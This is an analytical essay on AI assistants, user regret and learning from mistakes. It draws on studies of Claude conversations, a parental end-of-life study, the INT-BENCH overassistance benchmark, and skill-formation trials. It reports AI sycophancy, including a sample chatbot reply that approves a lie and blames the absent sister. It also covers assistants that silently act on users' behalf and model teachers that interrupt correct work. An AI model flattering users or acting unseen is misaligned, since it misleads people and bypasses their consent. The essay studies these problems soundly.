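Sharma and colleagues describe two groups of about fifty cases each. People who had sent messages Claude had written often regretted it immediately, while most of those who had acted on false beliefs still believed them.

One reason for the difference may be how quickly each group heard that something was wrong. Someone who sends an ex-partner an out-of-character message may get an angry reply within minutes, or find they've been blocked. Someone who believes the police are watching him gets no such reply. He can treat a flat phone battery as evidence, and if a friend tells him he is mistaken, he can decide the friend is involved. If he then ends the friendship, he loses someone who might have corrected him later.

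But the study's method exaggerates the contrast. An action counted only if the user expressed regret or resentment, or recognised that it didn't reflect their own judgement. Regret was therefore almost a requirement for inclusion in the first group, so the study can't show what share of people who send Claude's messages regret it. Many may be delighted with them. For false beliefs, stated conviction and action also counted as signs, so the lack of regret in that group is more informative.

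The researchers could see regret only if it appeared in the same conversation. If a man cut off his brother over an imagined plot and realised his mistake a month later, they could not tell him apart from a man who never realised it.

Low reported regret can therefore mean that nothing went wrong or that people never found out. We can write the share of conversations that lead to a report of regret as

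$$R = m \times d \times v$$

where

- $m$ is the share of conversations that leave the user with a mistake, either a new one or one they already had
- $d$ is the share of those mistakes that the user discovers
- $v$ is the share of discovered mistakes that the user regrets and reports.

Suppose a frank assistant leaves users with a mistake in 10% of conversations. Users discover 80% of these mistakes and report half of those they discover, so reported regret ($R$) is 4%. A flattering assistant leaves users with a mistake in 20% of conversations, but they discover only 20% of these mistakes and again report half, so reported regret is 2%. A developer who saw only $R$ would choose the flattering assistant, even though it leaves users with twice as many mistakes.

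The figures are invented, because nobody has measured $d$ for any assistant. To estimate it, researchers would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as the sister's account of the move or a check on whether the police were really watching. Sharma and colleagues had only the transcripts, from which Claude Opus 4.5 had to decide whether a belief was false. This is fairly easy when a user claims to be a time traveller and much harder when a user claims that a colleague is secretly in love with them.

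Other limits affect the rates themselves. To check the general ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations, and the model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The researchers checked the ratings for regretted actions and adopted beliefs against only a handful of examples. They estimated that the sample contained roughly 720 conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs and 270 in which users had acted against their own values, so each group of fifty was a fairly small part of the total. A language model also wrote the summaries, and the researchers noticed during development that some did not match the conversations. All the data came from the consumer version of one company's assistant.

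### When reassurance is right

The formula leaves out people who regret something although they made no mistake. Suppose a woman invites a friend to dinner, and a lorry hits his car on the way. She chose the date, she can easily picture him arriving safely on another evening, and she may blame herself for years. She did nothing wrong by inviting him, and an assistant that tells her so will lower her regret with the truth. If she has already gone over that evening many times, she has nothing more to learn from it.

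Some people are also too distressed to examine their conduct. In their instructions for rating moral judgements, Sharma and colleagues made an exception for reassurance during acute distress. They argue that in a crisis, a person's immediate safety should come before their independence.

Comfort might even help people who did do something wrong. The quiz experiments on failure suggested that people stop paying attention when a mistake threatens their self-image. If the man is defending himself against the idea that he is a terrible brother, he may not think about the lie. Assuring him that he isn't terrible might make it easier for him to think about what he did. This is plausible, but it needs a direct test.

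The nearest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, which varied both the tone of the replies and their verdict on what people had done. Some replies were warm and informal, while others were neutral and machine-like. The verdict affected how far people felt in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, but tone made no significant difference to either. A developer who wants fewer users to overlook their faults therefore probably gains little by making the assistant colder.

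A warm tone, comfort about a person's worth, and approval of what the person did are three different things. Suppose the man writes, "I told my sister I was ill and went to the football instead of helping her move. Now she won't speak to me. Am I a terrible brother?"

A chatbot could reply, "Not at all. You clearly needed a day off, and she should have booked movers." This makes him feel better by approving of what he did. It also blames his sister, even though the chatbot has almost no information about her.

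Or it could reply, "One broken promise doesn't make you a terrible brother. But you lied to her and left her to move alone, so I can see why she's angry. Do you want to work out what to say to her?" This reply reassures him about his character and also tells him what he did wrong, which he can still do something about.

If that reply had stopped after its first sentence, nothing in it would have been false. But he had asked about a specific thing he did, and people in Cheng and colleagues' research often took neutral replies as approval, so he might well have concluded that the lie didn't matter. When someone has done wrong and asks about it, an assistant that offers comfort should probably also give an honest view of the action. It should also allow for having heard only one side. If the man had said that his sister once threw a plate at him, the chatbot would have had much less reason to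 advise him to go and apologise.

Comfort about a person's worth can also become a problem when someone keeps asking for it. Sharma and colleagues found users who repeatedly asked Claude the same question, slightly reworded, about their health, their relationships or whether they had done something immoral. Some of these conversations ran to 200 exchanges or more. Claude answered consistently, but the users still wrote "are you sure?" or "just one more question". Many knew they were doing it, and Claude often pointed it out. Further reassurance evidently didn't settle the matter for these users, and it may have helped keep the habit going.

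If a developer asked the man the next morning whether he regretted anything about the conversation, he would probably report less regret if the chatbot had given the approving reply. He would have slept well and would still think his sister had overreacted. After the franker reply, he might have spent an uncomfortable evening writing an apology that she hadn't yet answered. Even a month after the approving reply, if he had never apologised and his sister still wasn't speaking to him, he might blame her temper and not the chatbot.

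## When preventing a mistake helps, and how to keep its lesson

Some mistakes teach nothing useful, and others do far more harm than their lesson is worth. Suppose the man's sister is clearing space on her phone and is about to delete the only recording of their late father's voice. An assistant that stops her helps her. Losing the recording would probably teach her to make backups, but she could learn that from a warning and keep the recording.

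People also gain little from mistakes in choices they will never face again. Someone winding up a parent's estate might miss a tax deadline, work out where they went wrong, and never have to file that return again. Other mistakes teach little because the person already knows the lesson. A nurse who has checked doses for twenty years may misread a label at the end of a night shift. An alarm that catches the error protects her patient without depriving her of a lesson, because she already knew she should check.

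Some people choose not to learn a task because they would rather spend the time on something else. A violinist who hands over her tax return may have done so to free up time for practising. If the assistant corrects a wrong figure without telling her, she misses a lesson she had already decided to skip. The choice is less clear for the man whose assistant prevents overdrafts. He may have decided that he never wants to think about his bills, or he may have just agreed to a setting that would stop the fees.

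### Parents and tragic decisions

Sparing people a choice may matter most when every option is terrible. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) compared parents in the United States and France whose newborn babies had died after the withdrawal of life support. American doctors asked the parents to decide, while French doctors made the decision themselves and presumed the parents' consent. The researchers analysed 19 interviews, nine American and ten French, with parents they had contacted two to three months after the death.

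The American parents often blamed themselves. "I felt I played a part in an execution," one mother said. Another kept asking herself "what if", and thought her son would still be alive if the doctors had left his ventilator in place. None of the French parents expressed guilt, and one said she couldn't regret a decision she hadn't made. The American parents' regret could hardly improve a later choice, since few of them would face such a decision again. Botti and colleagues regard withdrawing treatment as the medically better option in these cases, so there was probably no mistake to learn from.

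The hospitals differed in other ways, however. The American parents had to deal with more changes of staff, for example, and the French doctors gave less information. To isolate the effect of choosing, Botti and colleagues asked 177 students at an American university to imagine being the parents of Julie, a premature baby with a brain haemorrhage. Some students chose whether to withdraw her treatment. For others, the doctors explained both options and then decided to withdraw it. For the rest, the doctors announced the withdrawal without mentioning that they could have continued. The students then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 9. These averages leave out those who chose to continue treatment:

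| | Chose withdrawal themselves | Doctors chose after explaining both options | Doctors chose and mentioned only withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 7.35 | 6.61 | 7.53 |
| Confidence that the decision was best | 6.77 | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| Liked their own role | 1.60 | 6.54 | 5.77 |
| Would rather have had the other role | 2.74 | 4.76 | 4.48 |

Students who left the decision to the doctors felt better than those who chose for themselves, but only if they had heard about both options. Those who had not heard about the alternative felt about as bad as the students who chose. This counts against preventing mistakes silently, even when the only aim is to spare people pain. The students who chose hated having to choose, yet they were less willing to hand the decision over than the other students were to take it on.

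In another of the experiments, some students read that, in the doctors' opinion, there was "nothing else to be done" but withdraw treatment. Without this sentence, choosers scored 7.42 for negative feelings and non-choosers 6.40. With it, the scores were 6.81 and 6.89. Botti and colleagues conclude that choosers felt less responsible for the death. But the gap closed partly because non-choosers felt worse, so the sentence didn't comfort everyone. An assistant that used a sentence like this when there was a real alternative would be hiding that alternative from the user.

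These experiments measured what students imagined feeling, and the negative feelings included nervousness and sadness as well as guilt. Research with bereaved parents is more mixed. In a French study, *Context of a neonatal death affects parental perception of end-of-life care*, researchers asked parents how far they approved of a decision the medical team had already made. Parents who said in hospital that they had agreed to it were more anxious five months after the death, but parents who said so three months later were not. The study also cites research in which most parents could "well live" with the decision they had made.

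*Bereaved parents’ perspectives on their child’s end-of-life care* reports interviews in Switzerland in which parents of newborns wanted to take part in the discussion about withdrawing treatment but did not want to make the decision. Doctors can make this possible by explaining the options, listening, and then taking responsibility for the decision. None of these studies tested a computer program, so it is unclear whether one could relieve anyone of responsibility in the same way.

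### The dignity of risk

Protection can also take away something people have a right to. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, Perske (1972) argued that people with intellectual disabilities should have a "fair and prudent share" of risk. The term in his title was standard then and is now offensive. According to an introduction to the essay hosted by the University of Oregon, he went further than many of his peers, who wanted to integrate disabled people into ordinary housing, work and leisure but did not extend the argument to risk.

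Perske describes youth clubs in Stockholm whose disabled members had to find their own way to a clubroom in the city centre to become full members. After an outing to an unfamiliar district, they had to get home alone by asking strangers for directions and finding the right bus. In factories he saw people with intellectual disabilities operating heavy presses. A foreman whose workers were also deaf told him they couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so he taught them to watch for it.

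Perske thought that people need ordinary risks to develop, and that removing every risk insults them and lowers them in the eyes of others. He wrote that there can be a "dehumanizing indignity in safety". In his example, two teenagers at an institution asked to join the search for a lost boy. Staff had to get permission for them, and the teenagers then found him. The staff realised that 75 other young residents could have helped too, perhaps more quickly than the staff themselves.

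The evidence for the claim about development is thin, because Perske reports what he saw on a study tour and does not say how many people had accidents. The claim about dignity doesn't depend on people learning from their mistakes. If adults have a right to manage their own money, they have that right even if they make the same mistake every month.

Perske's standard was roughly that disabled people should take the risks that other people in the same situation take, not face every possible danger. He points out that officials demanded outside fire escapes and special wiring if a few disabled people moved into a two-storey house, but not if a professional moved in with a family of the same size. Current advice sets a similar limit. The Adult Down Syndrome Center summarises an article that recommends talking to families about the dignity of risk before a young person turns 18, teaching skills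 that make good decisions more likely, and keeping protections against serious harm.

By this standard, a bank that protected all its young customers from overdrafts without asking them would deny them a risk that most adults take. The man's case is different if he switched the assistant on himself and understood what it did, because people may also choose not to take a risk.

Leaders of the Stockholm clubs would sometimes plan a day out and then arrange to be "called away", so that the members had to manage without them. This may have taught the members a good deal, but they had not agreed to it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of dignity. An assistant that saw an overdraft coming and stayed quiet for the man's own good would be doing something similar.

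### A break-even rule

A simple rule can help to compare the cost of a mistake with the value of its lesson. The figures below are invented for illustration. Let

- $L$ be the loss if the mistake happens now
- $N$ be the number of later occasions on which the person will act without help
- $d$ be how much the lesson lowers the chance of an error on each of those occasions
- $M$ be the loss from each later error.

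The lesson is then worth $N \times d \times M$, and letting the mistake happen is better than silent prevention if

$$N \times d \times M > L$$

Suppose each overdraft costs the man $30. He is about to spend 12 months at a bank without an assistant, and paying the fee now would lower his chance of an overdraft by 20 percentage points in each of those months. The lesson is worth $12 \times 0.2 \times \$30 = \$72$. After subtracting the $30 fee, he is on average $42 better off than if the assistant had silently prevented the overdraft.

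An explained warning saves him the fee. If he learns 60% of the lesson from it, the warning is worth $43.20 to him, slightly more than making the mistake would be.

Now suppose a caller is about to trick him into transferring $40,000. He expects to meet one similar fraud later without help, and losing the money would lower his chance of falling for that one by only one percentage point. The lesson is worth $1 \times 0.01 \times \$40{,}000 = \$400$, so nobody should let him lose $40,000 to learn it. If a warning again conveys 60% of the lesson, the results compared with silent prevention are:

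| | Overdraft | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Let the mistake happen | $42 better | $39,600 worse |
| Give an explained warning | $43.20 better | $240 better |

The 60% is a guess, and for overdrafts it matters. A warning is better than the mistake if the share of the lesson it conveys is greater than

$$1 - \frac{L}{N \times d \times M}$$

which is about 58% here. If the man were going to manage alone for 24 months, the lesson would be worth $144 and the warning would have to convey more than 79% of it. For the fraud, the expression is negative, so even a warning that taught him nothing would be better than letting him lose the money. If he will always have the assistant, $N$ is zero and the lesson has no cash value at all.

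The rule counts only money, but distress and consent could also change the answer. If the man would have paid $50 to avoid the embarrassment of a failed card, his gain of $42 becomes a loss of $8. He might happily agree to let an assistant leave small mistakes alone, but he could reasonably feel betrayed if he found out it had done so without asking.

A mistake can also harm other people. If his rent payment fails, his landlord has to wait for the money, and if the nurse's alarm stays silent so that she learns to concentrate, her patient may die. The person harmed by a mistake should at least be the one who learns from it.

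Finally, the assistant has to guess $N$ and $d$. Suppose there is an even chance that the man will keep his assistant for good. The expected value of the lesson then falls from $72 to $36, so letting him pay the fee gains only $6, while the warning gains $21.60. An average $d$ of 0.2 might also mean that half of customers learn a great deal from a fee and half learn nothing, so half would pay $30 for no benefit. When a good decision turns out badly through luck, $d$ may even be negative, because the person learns to avoid a sensible choice. A warning is safer given this uncertainty because it does little harm if the guess is wrong.

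### When teaching makes today's decisions worse

The rule counts only occasions when the person acts without help. But even with an assistant, people often make the final decision, so their skill still affects the result. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* to show how this can create a tradeoff between accuracy now and accuracy later.

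In their example, an algorithm chooses which tests a doctor should run, and the doctor uses the results to estimate a patient's risk of disease. Each test has a true weight, meaning how much its result should change the estimate, and the doctor has her own belief about that weight:

| | True weight | Doctor's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Test 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Test 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

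Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overreacts to it. If the algorithm chooses a set of tests $A$, her average squared error is

$$\sum_{i \in A} (h_i - a_i)^2 + \sum_{i \notin A} a_i^2$$

where $a_i$ is the true weight of test $i$ and $h_i$ is her belief. The first sum is the error from misreading the tests she runs, and the second is the error from lacking the information in the others.

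With all three tests, her error for the first patient is 0.2525. With only tests 2 and 3, it is 0.0925, so an algorithm that cared only about this patient would leave out test 1. But suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. If she has run all three, her error falls to zero from the second patient on. If she has run only tests 2 and 3, it stays at 0.09, because she never learns to read test 1. The total errors are:

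| Patients so far | All three tests | Tests 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2525 | 0.0925 |
| 2 | 0.2525 | 0.1825 |
| 3 | 0.2525 | 0.2725 |
| 10 | 0.2525 | 0.9025 |

Teaching the doctor therefore pays off from the third patient. In the full model, the designer sets a patience parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and each patient counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before. Teaching adds 0.16 to the first error and saves 0.09 on every later one, so over an endless series of patients it is better when

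$$\frac{0.09\,\delta}{1-\delta} > 0.16$$

which means when $\delta$ is above 0.64. Noti and colleagues prove more generally that a more patient algorithm chooses more informative tests, and that it also does so when the person learns faster. They add that in an emergency it may be best to rely on what the person can already do.

This gives an assistant a reason to teach even if the person will never have to manage without it. The model is optimistic in some ways. It assumes that the algorithm knows exactly what the doctor believes and that using a test always brings her closer to the truth, but real doctors can draw the wrong conclusion from unlucky cases. The first patient also gets a less accurate diagnosis so that later patients can get better ones, and the total does not show whether the first patient would have agreed to this.

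Developers can build the same choice into a real system. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes an adaptive assistant by Zana Buçinca, Krzysztof Gajos and Maja Malaya that decides when to show a full recommendation, give part of an explanation or withhold the answer. They can train it to maximise either immediate accuracy or the user's learning. In two experiments, 316 and 964 people used it to choose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. Those using the version trained for accuracy made more accurate decisions than those who always received a recommendation and an explanation. This supports adapting the help to the person, but it doesn't show that anyone learned, because people made these decisions with the assistant's help.

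### Assistants that step in too soon

An assistant has to leave people time to find their own mistakes before it can preserve a lesson. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. In its benchmark, INT-BENCH, one model plays a student who writes out its reasoning, and another plays a teacher who reads that reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher either waits or sends one message before the student continues. The 1,500 problems covered mathematics, faulty computer code and brain teasers. The student, a small model named Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 43% of them alone.

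The four teacher models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, intervened on 90% of problems, on average after only 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved correctly. When the teachers could see the whole solution and knew whether it was right, they intervened on 54% of problems and almost never on those the student had solved correctly. They evidently interrupted good work because they were unsure whether the student would succeed and didn't wait to find out.

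Fifty people then played the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers:

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average point in the reasoning | 74% | 24% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |

People were more patient than the models, although both had the same incomplete information. When people did comment on work that would have turned out right, they sometimes praised it or pointed out a weak step. The models never offered simple confirmation.

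The models' messages helped with the problem at hand. About a quarter turned a wrong answer into a right one, and about 5% did the reverse. When the student then tried a related problem, having received help made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about human learning, because the simulated student also didn't benefit from seeing its own earlier attempt and whether it was correct. It may have been bad at learning from examples. The results about when the teachers intervened are more useful. Teo and colleagues got similar results with other student models, and when they told teachers to intervene only if truly necessary.

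### Practising where help makes a difference

An assistant can also let people make mistakes while limiting the damage. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tasks such as driving, where a person and a computer share the controls. Many such systems blend the two sets of commands. If the computer's commands have a weight of 0.8, the car mostly follows them, and a learner may think her own steering was better than it was.

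Proximal State Nudging aims to put learners in situations they are ready to learn from. It works as follows:

1. Learners attempt the task with and without help, and the system records how well they do from different situations, such as different positions and speeds on a track.
2. For each situation $s$, the system estimates how much better people do with help than alone. It converts the difference to a score between 0 and 1, called learnability and written $\phi(s)$. Situations that learners have already mastered score low, and so do those in which even help achieves little.
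3. The system considers several short routes from the learner's current position and scores each by its average learnability and its expected performance, with equal weight.
4. It steers the learner towards the route with the highest score.
5. It reduces its own control in the most learnable situations, from $\alpha$ to $\alpha(1-\phi(s))$. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\phi(s)$ is 0.75, the computer's weight falls to 0.2 and the learner does most of the driving.
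6. As the learner improves, the system updates its estimates.

The method assumes that people learn most where help makes the biggest difference. This is plausible but not always true. For example, a computer might rescue a car from a skid that no beginner could learn to control in an afternoon.

Srivastava and colleagues first tried the method on simulated students learning to land a spacecraft. Students trained this way landed successfully on their own more often than students trained with other kinds of assistance or with none. They also crashed less during practice than students trained without assistance. The researchers then tested 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half learned to race and half to park, with about ten people in each practice condition. The learnability estimates came from earlier novice drivers and stayed the same throughout.

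In racing, people who practised with the method improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as people who practised with ordinary blended control. Compared with people who practised alone, they had fewer than half as many collisions during practice and drove more smoothly afterwards, but their lap times improved less.

In parking, the clearest advantage came when people had to start from an unfamiliar angle, where they improved more than seven times as much as people who had used blended control. That ratio may exaggerate the difference if the blended-control group barely improved. Blended control led to fewer collisions during parking practice. Each session lasted about an hour, and nobody tested the drivers again.

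Rehearsal makes mistakes even less harmful. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy, and an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, a large effect. The man who lied to his sister could rehearse his apology, hear that it sounded like an excuse, and try again before he rang her.

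An overdraft assistant could apply the same idea by letting the man handle the days between his rent and his salary himself, and stepping in only if the likely loss exceeded a limit he had set. He would still get to practise, and he would have agreed to the risk.

### Telling people what the help did

Other designs leave the assistant's abilities unchanged and tell people how they have been using it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 704 people, reported in *Designing Against Deskilling*. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. During practice, most had an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only if they asked for it.

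After each practice problem, some participants received feedback that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. For example, someone who had asked for the answer would be told that the assistant had done the working. The feedback did not tell participants to ask for less help. Such feedback is called metacognitive because it concerns people's awareness of their own thinking.

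Other participants earned points according to how much they had done themselves. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had asked for guidance or nothing, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. One group received both the feedback and the points, and a control group had no AI. The average results were:

| | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test questions correct |
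|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the full answer on a given problem (odds ratio 0.47). It raised the odds of a correct test answer by about 51%, but the 95% interval runs from a 2% fall to a 133% rise. That increase was statistically significant only because the researchers predicted its direction in advance and used a one-sided test. The points had no significant effect on either outcome.

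About as many people asked for at least one answer whether or not they got feedback. But after asking for an answer, people who got feedback asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for those who didn't. The feedback seems to have interrupted a habit, although it didn't make people noticeably better at predicting how well they would do.

People who received the feedback did about as well on the test as people who had never had AI, so at best the feedback prevented a loss. There may have been little loss to prevent, because access to the assistant alone did not significantly lower scores. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the answer discouraged people from relying on it. Fewer than 40% of the people with AI asked it only for answers, whereas most of those with AI in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment said they used it mainly for answers.

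Prompting people to reflect doesn't always lead them to act. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which the odds of revising their work were about three times as high for those who received specific suggestions as for those who received only prompts to reflect. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The assistant might therefore send the man a monthly note explaining that it moved money three times because his rent is due before his salary arrives, and suggesting a specific remedy, such as asking his landlord for a later date.

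### What to measure beside regret

A company can't tell from ordinary usage data whether any of these designs preserves the lesson of a mistake. Fan argues that such data record what people do and produce with an assistant, but not whether they become able to do more on their own.

Fan proposes measuring unaided performance before and after a period of use:

$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$$

Here $K_0$ is what a person can do without the assistant at the start, and $K_1$ is what they can do without it later. The second test should come after a delay and include some new problems, so that people can't pass by remembering earlier answers. To find out whether the assistant caused a change, researchers would also need to randomise what kind of help people receive.

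The bank could test the man without making him incur any fees. It could show him a month of his own income and bills, hide the assistant's transfers, and ask him on which days the account would have run out. If it repeated the test after a year and compared his results with those of customers who had received warnings with explanations, it could estimate how much skill he had lost or failed to gain because of silent prevention.

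A second measure is whether people can explain a mistake they avoided. The bank could ask him, "What would have happened on the first of June, and why?" A good answer would mention that his rent leaves his account four days before his pay arrives. If he knew only that the app had sorted something out, the assistant would have prevented the overdraft without teaching him why it would have happened. The bank could also test whether he understood the cause by asking, "If your next employer pays you on the tenth, which bills would you move?"

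He needs both tests, because people can understand a mistake and still repeat it. The chess players could explain how the button was affecting their game but kept pressing it. Someone might also learn to avoid overdrafts by habit without being able to say why, and the habit would work until his bills changed.

Reported regret would still be useful alongside these measures, since neither a test nor an explanation shows whether the help left someone miserable. A developer could combine regret and skill by adding unaided performance, $A_T$, to the earlier training objective:

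$$J'(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[S_0 - \lambda R_T + \mu A_T\right]$$

The new weight $\mu$ is how much the developer values a gain in unaided performance. With $\mu$ above zero, an overdraft assistant that explains its warnings can outscore a silent one even if users find the warnings slightly annoying. But if the developer used the same weight for everybody, the assistant would push lessons on people who don't want them. The violinist would probably set it to zero for her tax return, and the man might want it higher for his rent than for his phone bill. The developer would have to ask users which tasks they want to be able to do alone, and ask again when they change jobs or banks.
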